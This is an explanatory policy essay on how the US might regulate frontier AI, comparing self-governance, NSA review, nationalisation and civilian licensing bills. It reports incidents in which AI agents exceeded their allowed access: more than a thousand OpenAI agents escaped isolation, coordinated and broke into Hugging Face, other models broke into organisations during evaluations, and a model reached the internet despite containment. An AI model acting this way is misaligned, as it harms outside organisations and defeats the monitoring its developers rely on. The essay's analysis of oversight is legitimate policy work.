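In its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor reported the change under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

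OpenAI had added a similar exception in 2025. AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that the company may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

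There is a reasonable argument for both exceptions. If a careful developer pauses and a careless one continues, the careless one will build the most capable model, and the pause may have made things worse. But a developer loses much more by pausing when its competitors are close behind than when it has a comfortable lead, and these policies allow it to continue when they are close behind.

This is strong evidence against relying on voluntary pledges alone, because it comes from the companies' own policies rather than from guesses about their motives. It also supports Clark's point about collective action. Anthropic kept its framework and many other commitments, but it replaced the pledge that would have been most expensive to keep with regular public reports on risk.

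### How late the authorities learned of incidents

The agent incidents of 2026 test self-government in a different way, because it depends on developers noticing when something has gone wrong and telling others.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. More than 1,000 agents had escaped the environments meant to isolate them, and some had worked together, KMUW reports. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report. OpenAI therefore could not have told any government that it was responsible until a week after the attack ended.

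Other cases took longer to emerge. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during evaluations, about three months after the earliest case in April. It later reported a fourth. Between May and August, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. In mid-October, MeriTalk was still describing this case as recently reported. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites over the summer.

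None of these incidents is known to have injured anyone. They matter partly because of the delay, since a government that learns of a break-in months later cannot warn other targets or help contain it. A developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed, so in the first week after the Hugging Face incident, better monitoring would have helped more than a stricter reporting deadline, which would have helped little. OpenAI now says it monitors its frontier models in most settings, including whenever staff use them with tools.

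Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the consequences of such incidents would grow as models improved. Nat Purser, whose research institute supports compulsory audits, told AP in December that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do. If she is right, developers' knowledge advantage over outsiders may matter less over time, because they too will understand their own models less well.

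Defenders of self-government can reply that the companies disclosed most of these cases themselves, even though state incident-reporting laws probably would not have required it. They can also point out that government testers had similar accidents, as UK AISI did in July. A rule requiring approval before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents were in an internal evaluation.

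That last reply is persuasive against a regulator that examines only finished models, but less so against rules on how developers contain and monitor models during testing, or on how soon they must report an escape. OpenAI had announced tighter containment a month before the incident of 20 September, and a model still reached the internet. The company caught it and stopped, which counts in its favour, but OpenAI is also the public's main source on how the halt was carried out and how long it lasted.

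## The view that defence and intelligence agencies should lead

A government that does not want to rely on OpenAI's account of what happened in September needs people who can examine the models themselves. Representative Josh Gottheimer, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the NSA, thinks those people should work for the agency. He would require developers to hand over their most powerful models before releasing them. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he welcomes Trump's June order as a step in the right direction but complains that it "lacks real teeth". He reasoned that Anthropic had cooperated voluntarily over Mythos, but that the country could not trust every developer to do the same.

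Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, represents this view more through his position than his proposals. Since October he has led what *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) calls "broad domestic technology and economic policy discussions", an unusual job for an intelligence chief. But *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that his task force is concentrating on current law. Clayton has talked about getting incident reports from developers rather than approving their models. He mainly contributes to this view by arguing that advanced AI is a contest with foreign powers.

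### What the agencies can offer

A tester can judge whether a model would help an attacker only by knowing what attackers can already do and which defences would stop them. Much of that knowledge is secret. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, because a tester without access to real weapons data cannot tell whether a model's answer about them is dangerous or merely wrong. From 2024 Anthropic let the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American arsenal, test Claude. The two then built a filter to separate dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025) reports that the filter was right 96 percent of the time in preliminary tests.

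This supports giving government experts a role, though not necessarily the NSA. The nuclear administration is part of the Energy Department, while the NSA's secret knowledge is mostly about codes, communications and hacking. The NSA has no obvious advantage in judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

Gottheimer also argued, at an event in Washington on 17 November, that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers, according to MeriTalk. They do lack the clearances today, but the government could grant them, as it already does for employees of private defence contractors. Capacity depends mostly on money. Limited capacity is a fair criticism of CAISSI, the civilian testing centre, but Congress could increase its budget, which is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's,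 according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

A frontier model is also worth stealing, particularly a version without safeguards. The agencies have buildings and networks designed to keep foreign spies out. In October prosecutors accused a Saudi software engineer at OpenAI of hiding a recording device in a conference room where staff discussed research and dealings with governments. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* quotes Clayton as calling the case evidence of "the lengths that people will go to try and supplant our leadership", although he did not say a state was behind it.

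The agencies' own security record is mixed. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the NSA. WannaCry, the malicious software that disrupted British hospitals in May 2017, used one of these tools. The American and British governments linked the hackers behind it to North Korea. A model is probably safer in an NSA building than in a start-up's office, but a leak from the NSA could be very damaging.

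Speed is another attraction, since Congress can take years to pass a law, while the export order against Anthropic came three days after Fable 5's release. Clayton says that after Anthropic's agents filed unfinished visa applications, "we immediately told Anthropic" to help the affected bodies patch their systems (MeriTalk). But the Commerce Department, a civilian body, issued the export order. The speed came from executive power in general, and a civilian regulator with emergency powers might act just as fast.

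### War and espionage

The remaining argument is that advanced AI falls within these agencies' ordinary work. Clayton told CNBC in October that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea all have significant technical capability and that "we need to stay ahead of them" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage*). Gottheimer also worries about smaller groups. He told a hearing in July that the attacks of 11 September 2001 took years of planning and dozens of people, whereas AI lets "a small cell or a hostile government move at machine speed" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer).

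Frudd summarises a report that Anthropic published in September, which found that the Iranian government had used Anthropic's models to track and target US Navy ships in the Middle East. An operation linked to China had used Claude to track Uyghurs who had joined the Syrian army and to try to recruit them as spies. An intelligence agency would understand the purpose of those operations much better than Anthropic, but it was Anthropic that reported them. A test before release could not have revealed who would later use the model. For this kind of danger, a steady exchange of information between developers and agencies may be more useful than a 30-day review.

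Clayton's argument about staying ahead is also hard to reconcile with any review that delays a release. He wants the government to know about each step but says it should not be "holding people back". Gottheimer believes the country can beat China and still check its models before release, and his bill limits how long the checks may take.

### The American AI Security Act

In June 2025 Gottheimer and three colleagues from both parties introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would have the NSA write a guide to protecting American AI from theft by foreign adversaries (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation*, 2025). The American AI Security Act, which he announced on 18 September 2026 and is sponsoring with the Republican Mike Lawler, deals with dangers from the models themselves.

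The act would make the NSA's review compulsory. The Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Pentagon, the NSA and other officials. Developers would have to hand over the model, its test results and their plans for deploying it.

If a developer handed over a model on 1 March, the NSA would have until 31 March to review it. The agency could extend the review to 30 April, but New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that the bill allows only one extension. The developer could then release the model, generally after making any changes the agency recommended, or unchanged if the agency had not finished its review.

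In CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*, Gottheimer says reviewers would tell a developer either "This is OK" or "Make these changes". Neither is a flat refusal, but a developer would be stuck if the NSA recommended a fix that nobody knew how to make. Commerce's regulations would therefore need to limit what the NSA could recommend.

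The deadline rule protects developers from officials who delay a model by doing nothing. But it also means that a dangerous model could reach the public because the NSA was short of staff, and outsiders could not easily tell this from a clean result. Under American drug law, by contrast, a company still has to wait for approval if the Food and Drug Administration misses its target date. The choice between the two rules depends on whether it seems worse to delay a safe model or to release a dangerous one, and someone who thinks AI could help cause mass deaths should probably prefer the drug rule. Gottheimer may have judged that a bill with that rule could not pass.

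The bill would leave some AI dangers outside the NSA's responsibility. Gottheimer and Lawler's separate Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST, a civilian agency, write national standards for controlling AI agents. The NSA also cannot review Chinese open-weight models before their release. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act, introduced in October, would only keep such models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them.

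The sponsors of other bills also regard AI as a security problem, but would give the same task to other departments. In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and colleagues from both parties proposed an office in the Commerce Department to review models for national security risks. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) says the bill, now defunct, would have prohibited developers from deploying risky models. A bipartisan bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

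Gottheimer's bill went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence. It will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, so he will probably have to introduce it again. Democrats will then hold both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Gottheimer has named national security and critical infrastructure as the places to start.

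### Proposals for a state-run AI project

Under any of these bills, private companies would still decide what to build. Some people think the state should control that too.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He argued that no start-up could protect such a system from Chinese spies. He also expected AI to automate AI research and then advance very quickly to superintelligence, which would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He did not think a private chief executive should command superintelligence, whereas the military has a chain of command and long experience with dangerous weapons. He thought the companies might join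 the project more or less voluntarily, and he did not expect soldiers to seize their laboratories. The companies might end up with a relationship to the Pentagon like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The programme, proposed in the commission's November 2024 report, would aim to reach AGI first. The specific measures were long-term government contracts for AI and data-centre companies and top priority in defence supply chains. The companies would keep their models, so the proposal is closer to buying fighter aircraft than to the Manhattan Project.

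Charles Jennings, a former AI executive, went further in a 2023 Politico article, *There's Only One Way to Control AI: Nationalization*. He argued that the technology was too dangerous to leave to companies competing for profit. He wanted the state involved mainly to keep AI under control, whereas Aschenbrenner and the commission mainly wanted the country to win a race. A project meant to win a race might well take risks that would be unacceptable in one meant to keep AI under control.

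Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would notice a project on this scale and respond. China might sabotage it or start its own. Rose Hadshar and colleagues at Forethought, a research group, argued in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024) that a single project would also concentrate too much power. Aschenbrenner could answer the first objection that the race already exists. His answer to the second is weaker, because a chain of command protects the public only if the people at the top obey the law.

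In 2026 the Trump administration moved towards controlling who could use models, but companies still owned them. It came closest to commandeering a model when Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. In November 2025 Trump ordered a national AI effort, the Genesis Mission, and compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. However, the Energy Department runs it, and its purpose is to speed up scientific research.

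### The NSA and cryptography

The NSA has tried to steer a civilian technology before. Governments did nearly all the serious work on cryptography until businesses began to need protection for their computer data. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, requested a cipher that anyone could use. IBM submitted one, and the bureau asked the NSA to evaluate it.

The NSA both strengthened and weakened the cipher that the government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard. According to the agency's declassified history, it helped IBM improve the cipher's internal tables so that they would resist every attack except trying all the possible keys. The tables did hold up against differential cryptanalysis, a technique that academic researchers did not publish until around 1990. But the NSA also pressed IBM to shorten the key from the planned 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56.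 Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so the compromise made a complete search 256 times easier. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, found a key in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000.

The NSA also tried to slow publication. In 1978 the government put secrecy orders on two private inventions, then lifted both within months after protests. In 1981 a study group that included academics and an NSA lawyer recommended a voluntary arrangement in which researchers would send papers to the agency before publishing them but could ignore its advice. This arrangement is the closest precedent for the review in Trump's order. It was not backed by anything like the influence the agency now has over large companies, and open research on cryptography kept growing.

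Export controls lasted longer. For much of the 1990s American companies could generally sell only weak encryption abroad, often with 40-bit keys. Damien Doligez, a French student, broke such a key in 1995 after about eight days of spare computer time. Foreign competitors sold stronger products, so people abroad could still get good encryption. President Clinton eased the rules in 1996, and his administration lifted most of the remaining limits in January 2000. The controls left a weakness in ordinary people's software that outlasted them. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

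The White House tried a different approach in April 1993 with the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a secret NSA cipher while the government kept a copy of each key. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T showed how users could block the government's access. Few people bought the chip, and the government abandoned the plan.

The NSA's work on IBM's tables is good evidence for Gottheimer's view. The agency had real secret knowledge, and a civilian standards agency working alone might have approved a worse cipher. But the government failed when it tried to keep a useful technology weak or scarce after outsiders had learned to make it.

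The government could probably control frontier AI more easily than it controlled encryption. A student could write an encryption program, but training a frontier model takes enormous computing clusters that few companies have, and the most capable models mostly stay on those companies' machines. The June export order removed two models from use worldwide within hours, which no order could have done to encryption software already on people's computers. Open-weight models are much more like encryption software, because people can download them and keep copies.

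The advantage in expertise has also shifted from the NSA to the developers. The agency brought decades of secret research to its work with IBM, but it depends on AI developers for much of what it needs to know about AI.

In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council reviewed American policy on encryption. Thirteen of its 16 members had clearances to see the classified material, and they concluded that the public could debate the policy reasonably without it. This weakens any claim that only insiders can judge what the rules should be, although secrets may matter more for the narrower task of testing a particular model.

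### Secrecy and state control of the atom

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project from 1942 and tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. After the war Congress had to decide who would control the technology. An early bill would have given military officers a large role, and many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned against it. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, gave control to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission instead. This history counts against citing the bomb as a reason to put defence agencies in charge of AI.

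The state's control was otherwise almost complete. The commission owned the country's fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and the plants that made it. The act also created a category of "restricted data", which covered weapons design, the production of fissile material and its use for power. Such information was secret as soon as anyone thought of it, even if that person was a private citizen working alone.

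This system kept nuclear weapons and their materials out of private hands, which was its most important aim. It was less successful at keeping secrets from other governments. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, helped by spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with official access to the wartime work. The act also cut off Britain, which had contributed scientists to the Manhattan Project, and Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958. It is unclear whether the White House framework lets developers share models with UK AISI, and this creates a similar risk of driving an ally away.

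State ownership also held back civilian nuclear power, and after eight years Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private companies own and run reactors under licence. The government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. The commission now had to both promote and regulate the industry. Critics doubted that it could do both, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave responsibility for safety to a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

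The secrecy rules survived but had limits too. In March 1979 the government got a court order to stop The Progressive magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author had used only unclassified sources. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper printed similar information.

Nuclear controls worked in large part because fissile material is hard to make, and nobody can build a bomb without it, even if they know how one works. Training AI similarly requires advanced chips that are hard to make, so export controls on them have some chance of working. But a trained model is a file, so anyone who steals a copy has the finished product and can run it with far less computing power than the developer needed to train it. AI secrecy would therefore have to work better than nuclear secrecy did, while protecting something that many employees use every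 day.

The government had also built the nuclear industry itself, so in 1946 it had very little to take from private owners. Frontier AI belongs to companies and their investors, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, so nationalisation would be expensive. Staff who did not want to work for the government could leave. Contracts of the kind Aschenbrenner described would avoid much of this, but the companies would keep some power to say no, as Anthropic did to the Pentagon.

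AI differs most from nuclear technology in its civilian use. When the 1946 act passed, no homes ran on nuclear power, so secrecy took nothing away from the public, whereas hundreds of millions of people already use AI models. Congress could also license private reactors in 1954 without licensing private bombs, because the two are different machines and most power reactors run on fuel that would not work in a weapon. The same AI model, however, is often useful for both civilian work and attacks. A bank needs Mythos to find flaws in its software, and an attacker would want it to find the same flaws.

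## The view that a civilian regulator should decide

A bank that cannot get access to Mythos has no official way to appeal, and neither does Anthropic. Some members of Congress want a civilian agency created by statute to make such decisions. The agency would publish its rules, explain its decisions and fine companies that broke the rules, and developers could challenge it in court. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has gone furthest towards this with a bill that would require developers to get official approval before releasing an advanced model.

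This view predates the current dispute. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly argued for licensing powerful models before official opinion in Washington turned against regulation. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed keeping advanced AI systems off the market until they met safety criteria in an Energy Department testing programme, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

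### The case for a statute

Schiff argues against self-regulation because companies face "too much profit motive, too much of a collective action problem" (quoted in MeriTalk, *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he adds that Congress already let technology companies regulate themselves on social media, and that this approach failed.

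That argument supports some form of government control, but it doesn't favour a civilian regulator over the NSA. The reason to prefer a regulator is that a statute would also restrain officials. The June export order gave Anthropic no details of the danger and relied on a doubtful reading of export law. Under ordinary American administrative law, a regulator would generally have to publish a proposed rule, consider comments and explain its decisions well enough for a court to review them. A developer whose model failed would know which requirement it had missed. The government would benefit too, because nobody could seriously argue that a law written for hosted models didn't cover them.

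A civilian regulator would also have less of a stake in the models than the NSA or the rest of the Pentagon, which may want to use them. However, the three most detailed bills would all put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists partly to promote American business. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission over a similar conflict between promoting an industry and regulating it. The president can also fire the Commerce Secretary at will, so a regulator in that department would not necessarily be independent of the White House.

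### How an aircraft gets approved

Jay Clayton and David Sacks have both compared AI regulation to aviation, Clayton approvingly and Sacks as a warning. A manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner in the United States applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate, which approves the design. The manufacturer and the FAA first settle which published safety standards apply. If the aircraft has a feature that the standards do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

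The manufacturer then has to use calculations, ground tests and test flights to show that the design meets each standard. For an airliner, any failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. FAA staff check some of the evidence and leave the rest to approved employees of the manufacturer. Once the FAA has certified the design, the manufacturer can build copies, but each one needs its own airworthiness certificate before it flies.

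The FAA keeps its power after the aircraft enters service. Manufacturers must report certain failures, generally within 24 hours of confirming them. The FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which makes it illegal to fly an aircraft until the owner makes a repair. In an emergency, it can ground a fleet at once. A company that loses a certificate can appeal to a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, and then to a court.

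A manufacturer that changes an approved design must work out how significant the change is. Minor changes need little new review, but major ones need fresh approval for the parts they affect. This process went wrong with Boeing's 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in March 2017 as a variant of an aircraft first certified in 1967. During development, Boeing had made a piece of flight-control software more powerful, and key FAA officials did not know the full extent of the change. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months from March 2019.

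### What would transfer to a model

Special conditions would transfer easily to AI, because new models often have abilities that nobody wrote a test for. Airworthiness directives might work better for hosted models than for aircraft, since a developer can fix or withdraw every copy at once, while an airline may need months to bring in its whole fleet for repairs.

The numerical standard used for aircraft would not transfer to AI. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from records of millions of hours of flight, but nobody can yet calculate how often a model will help someone break into a hospital's computers, partly because attackers change their methods when a safeguard stops them. Aircraft certification also deals mainly with accidents, and much less with what a hijacker might do with a sound aircraft. A licensing law for AI would therefore depend much more on its testers' judgement,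 and the right of appeal would be less useful because a court would have no agreed measurement to check that judgement against.

The other difficulty is that models change after release. A developer may retrain a model, give it new tools or loosen a safeguard several times a year, and customers connect it to their own software. The regulator would soon have an unmanageable backlog if it had to approve every change, but if it approved only the original model, the licence would soon describe a product that no longer existed. American law on medical devices has a useful compromise. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to get a plan for future changes approved in advance, then make those changes without returning to the regulator. An AI licence could similarly approve stricter refusals and routine repairs in advance, but require new tests when a developer added a large amount of training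 or gave the model control of new systems. The 737 MAX is also a reason to retest the whole model from time to time, because a series of small changes can add up to a different product.

The FAA's timetable would be too slow for AI. Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in 2012 and received it about five years later, by which time a language model would be obsolete.

### The four bills

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she introduced in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte. The AI Kill Switch Act, also from July, is by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran.

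The table compares the four bills. A dash means the source does not cover that point. The source is Hashim and colleagues' comparison for the first three bills and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) for the fourth.

| | MONITOR | SAFE AI (draft) | FRONTIER (revised) | AI Kill Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible agency | New regulator in Commerce | New regulator in Commerce | New regulator in Commerce | Homeland Security |
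| Coverage threshold | – | – | More than 10²⁶ operations in the July version | Over $100 million of computing, and at least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year |
| Before release | Developer needs approval; independent organisations do the testing | Government evaluators test the model, which must meet government standards | Independent organisations review the developer; no binding federal safety standards | No approval; developer must be able to shut the system down |
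| Power to intervene | Government can block dangerous models | Commerce Secretary can block a release and issue emergency halting orders | Commerce Secretary can suspend a model | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown |
| Security agencies | – | – | – | Homeland Security consults intelligence officials before an order |
| Penalties | – | Civil penalties; liability for unintended actions against third parties | $1 million per violation in the June draft | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |
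| State law | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | – |

SAFE gives officials the most control. Its evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. The Commerce Department's testing centre could also limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities and require a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy describes the bill more modestly as bringing in "an outside set of eyes" and giving companies clear rules.

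The emergency powers in SAFE would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, the evaluators might not begin regular work until December 2028. Until then, the government could stop models but would lack most of the testing meant to guide that decision.

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three bills that set up a regulator in the Commerce Department. It would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside reviews. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, traces these duties to the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill, the version introduced in July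 let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development as well as its deployment.

FRONTIER's treatment of state law has changed most. The July version would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan published a summary of a revision that would let state laws stand if they are more protective, although she had not released the full text by the end of the month (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). The change answers a complaint by Bullock (2026) in *Congress Should Do Something*. He thought the June draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but that it would do more harm than good because it displaced so much state law. The revision also led to the loss of FRONTIER's Republican co-sponsor, at least for now, though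 Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte.

The Kill Switch Act has the largest penalties. A developer with $2 billion in annual revenue that defied an emergency order would owe a year's revenue in fines after 100 days. But as Broadband Breakfast describes the act's revenue test, a newly released model might not be covered, because it earned nothing in the previous year. Fable 5, for example, had been on sale for three days when Commerce acted against it. Homeland Security could perhaps cover such models by treating every version of Claude as one system.

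The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. It might therefore not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, which helped prompt the bill and began in an internal test of an unreleased model. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

Unlike the American AI Security Act, none of these four bills would make the NSA the main reviewer. The Kill Switch Act comes closest to giving the intelligence agencies a formal role, because it would require Homeland Security to consult the Director of National Intelligence (Kyler 2026, *Legislation to control AI is promising*). A civilian regulator would still need help from people with security clearances to test for nuclear dangers, but it could get that help without giving them the final decision.

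### One model under MONITOR and FRONTIER

Suppose a developer wants to release a closed model on 1 June. The model was trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and both bills would cover it. An independent testing organisation finds that, without its safeguards, the model can break into a poorly defended water company's network by itself. The safeguards stop most attempts to make it do this, but not all. The testers can't say how likely a real attacker would be to succeed.

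Under MONITOR, the developer could not release the model on 1 June unless the regulator had approved it. The regulator could withhold approval until the developer strengthened the safeguards, without having to prove that an attack was coming. If the regulator had too few staff to read the test results, the release would also be delayed, unless the law set a deadline.

Under FRONTIER the developer would publish its plan for managing the risk and go through the outside review, but the poor result would not stop the release, because the bill sets no binding federal safety standards. The developer could launch on 1 June unless the Commerce Secretary found an "imminent catastrophic risk", the phrase in Crowell & Moring's account of the bill. One vulnerable water company and an unknown attacker would probably not be enough. If somebody used the model in a serious attack in July, the secretary would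 have a much better case for suspending it.

The two bills would probably produce the same result for a model that was clearly about to help cause mass deaths. They probably would for a harmless model too, though MONITOR might delay it. They differ when the evidence is uncertain, as it usually was in 2026, because MONITOR makes the developer wait until the regulator is satisfied, while FRONTIER lets the developer go ahead until the government has found a grave danger.

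Later intervention could still be necessary under MONITOR. A licensing body may well have approved Fable 5, because the jailbreak that worried officials surfaced only after its launch. If the licensing law had no quick way to suspend an approved model, officials would have been in the same position as they were in June.

The regulator also needs the capacity to do the work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this point about a similar proposal from OpenAI, whose requirement to test before release would constrain developers only to the extent that the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, had the staff and tools to keep up. If the regulator were underfunded, MONITOR would lead to either long delays or approvals that meant little. Under FRONTIER, releases would continue, and the lack of scrutiny would be harder to notice.

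### Small firms

Industry groups object that rules like these favour companies that can afford lawyers. Matt Schruers, who runs a trade association for technology companies, argued in December that inconsistent state requirements are especially expensive for smaller businesses (Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). NetChoice, another industry group, said the audits and data-sharing in the June draft could expose developers' trade secrets (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

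The bills mostly do not cover the smallest firms. A start-up that builds an accounting tool on another company's model has not trained a model with 10²⁶ operations, and a company that can spend $100 million on computing can probably afford to write a safety plan. The objection is stronger for a developer trying to become the sixth or seventh company at the frontier. A newcomer with one product earns nothing until it gets approval, while an established company can keep selling last year's model. Congress could reduce the problem with review deadlines and lower fees. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, charges more than $4 million to review a new drug with clinical data but can waive the fee for a small company's first application.

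Licensing can also reach much further than these bills. Representative Pramila Jayapal has published a framework, not yet a bill, under which every AI company would need a federal charter, like a national bank. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress and would have to renew their charters every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that the framework does not define "AI company". The accounting start-up might therefore need a charter, which would make the objection about small firms a serious one.

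### Capture by the companies

Large developers may shape the regulator to suit themselves. In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results.

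Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft was much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. A statute can narrow the government's power as well as create it. Anthropic had lost two products to an export order four months earlier and had an obvious interest in a high threshold for blocking models, although it also had a fair complaint about how officials had treated it. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

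On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a stricter outline. It would let the government block models that testing showed to be unsafe and give evaluators "employee-like access". It also included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). The October criticism may have influenced the change, but Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September.

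Companies can want regulation both for safety and for commercial advantage. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many of the developers' views on safety are "very genuinely held". He also thinks the companies are commercially vulnerable to cheaper rivals, which strict rules could hold back.

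Regulatory capture can continue after a law passes. The FAA relied on Boeing employees for much of the checking on the 737 MAX, and in 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the flight-control software. An AI regulator would also be tempted to rely on developers' staff, because the developers have most of the experts. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent than private assessors while there are only about five frontier developers. This is a reason to prefer SAFE to MONITOR and FRONTIER, if the government can hire enough people.

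Defenders of a regulator can reply that the companies already have influence, and that a statute would make it easier to see. Three developers reviewed the White House framework before it was final, and the public still can't read it. If they lobbied over a published rule, rivals and safety groups could read and challenge it. But a statute alone would not end the informal system. Commerce could still send a confidential export letter to a developer whose model the new regulator had approved, unless Congress also limited that power.

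### Thresholds that go out of date

A fixed computation threshold is a poor guide to danger over several years. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, so a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations in 2028 may be more capable than one trained with more in 2026. The dollar threshold in the Kill Switch Act is also affected by computing getting cheaper. If the price halved, a training run that now costs $150 million would cost $75 million, and the same model would fall outside the act.

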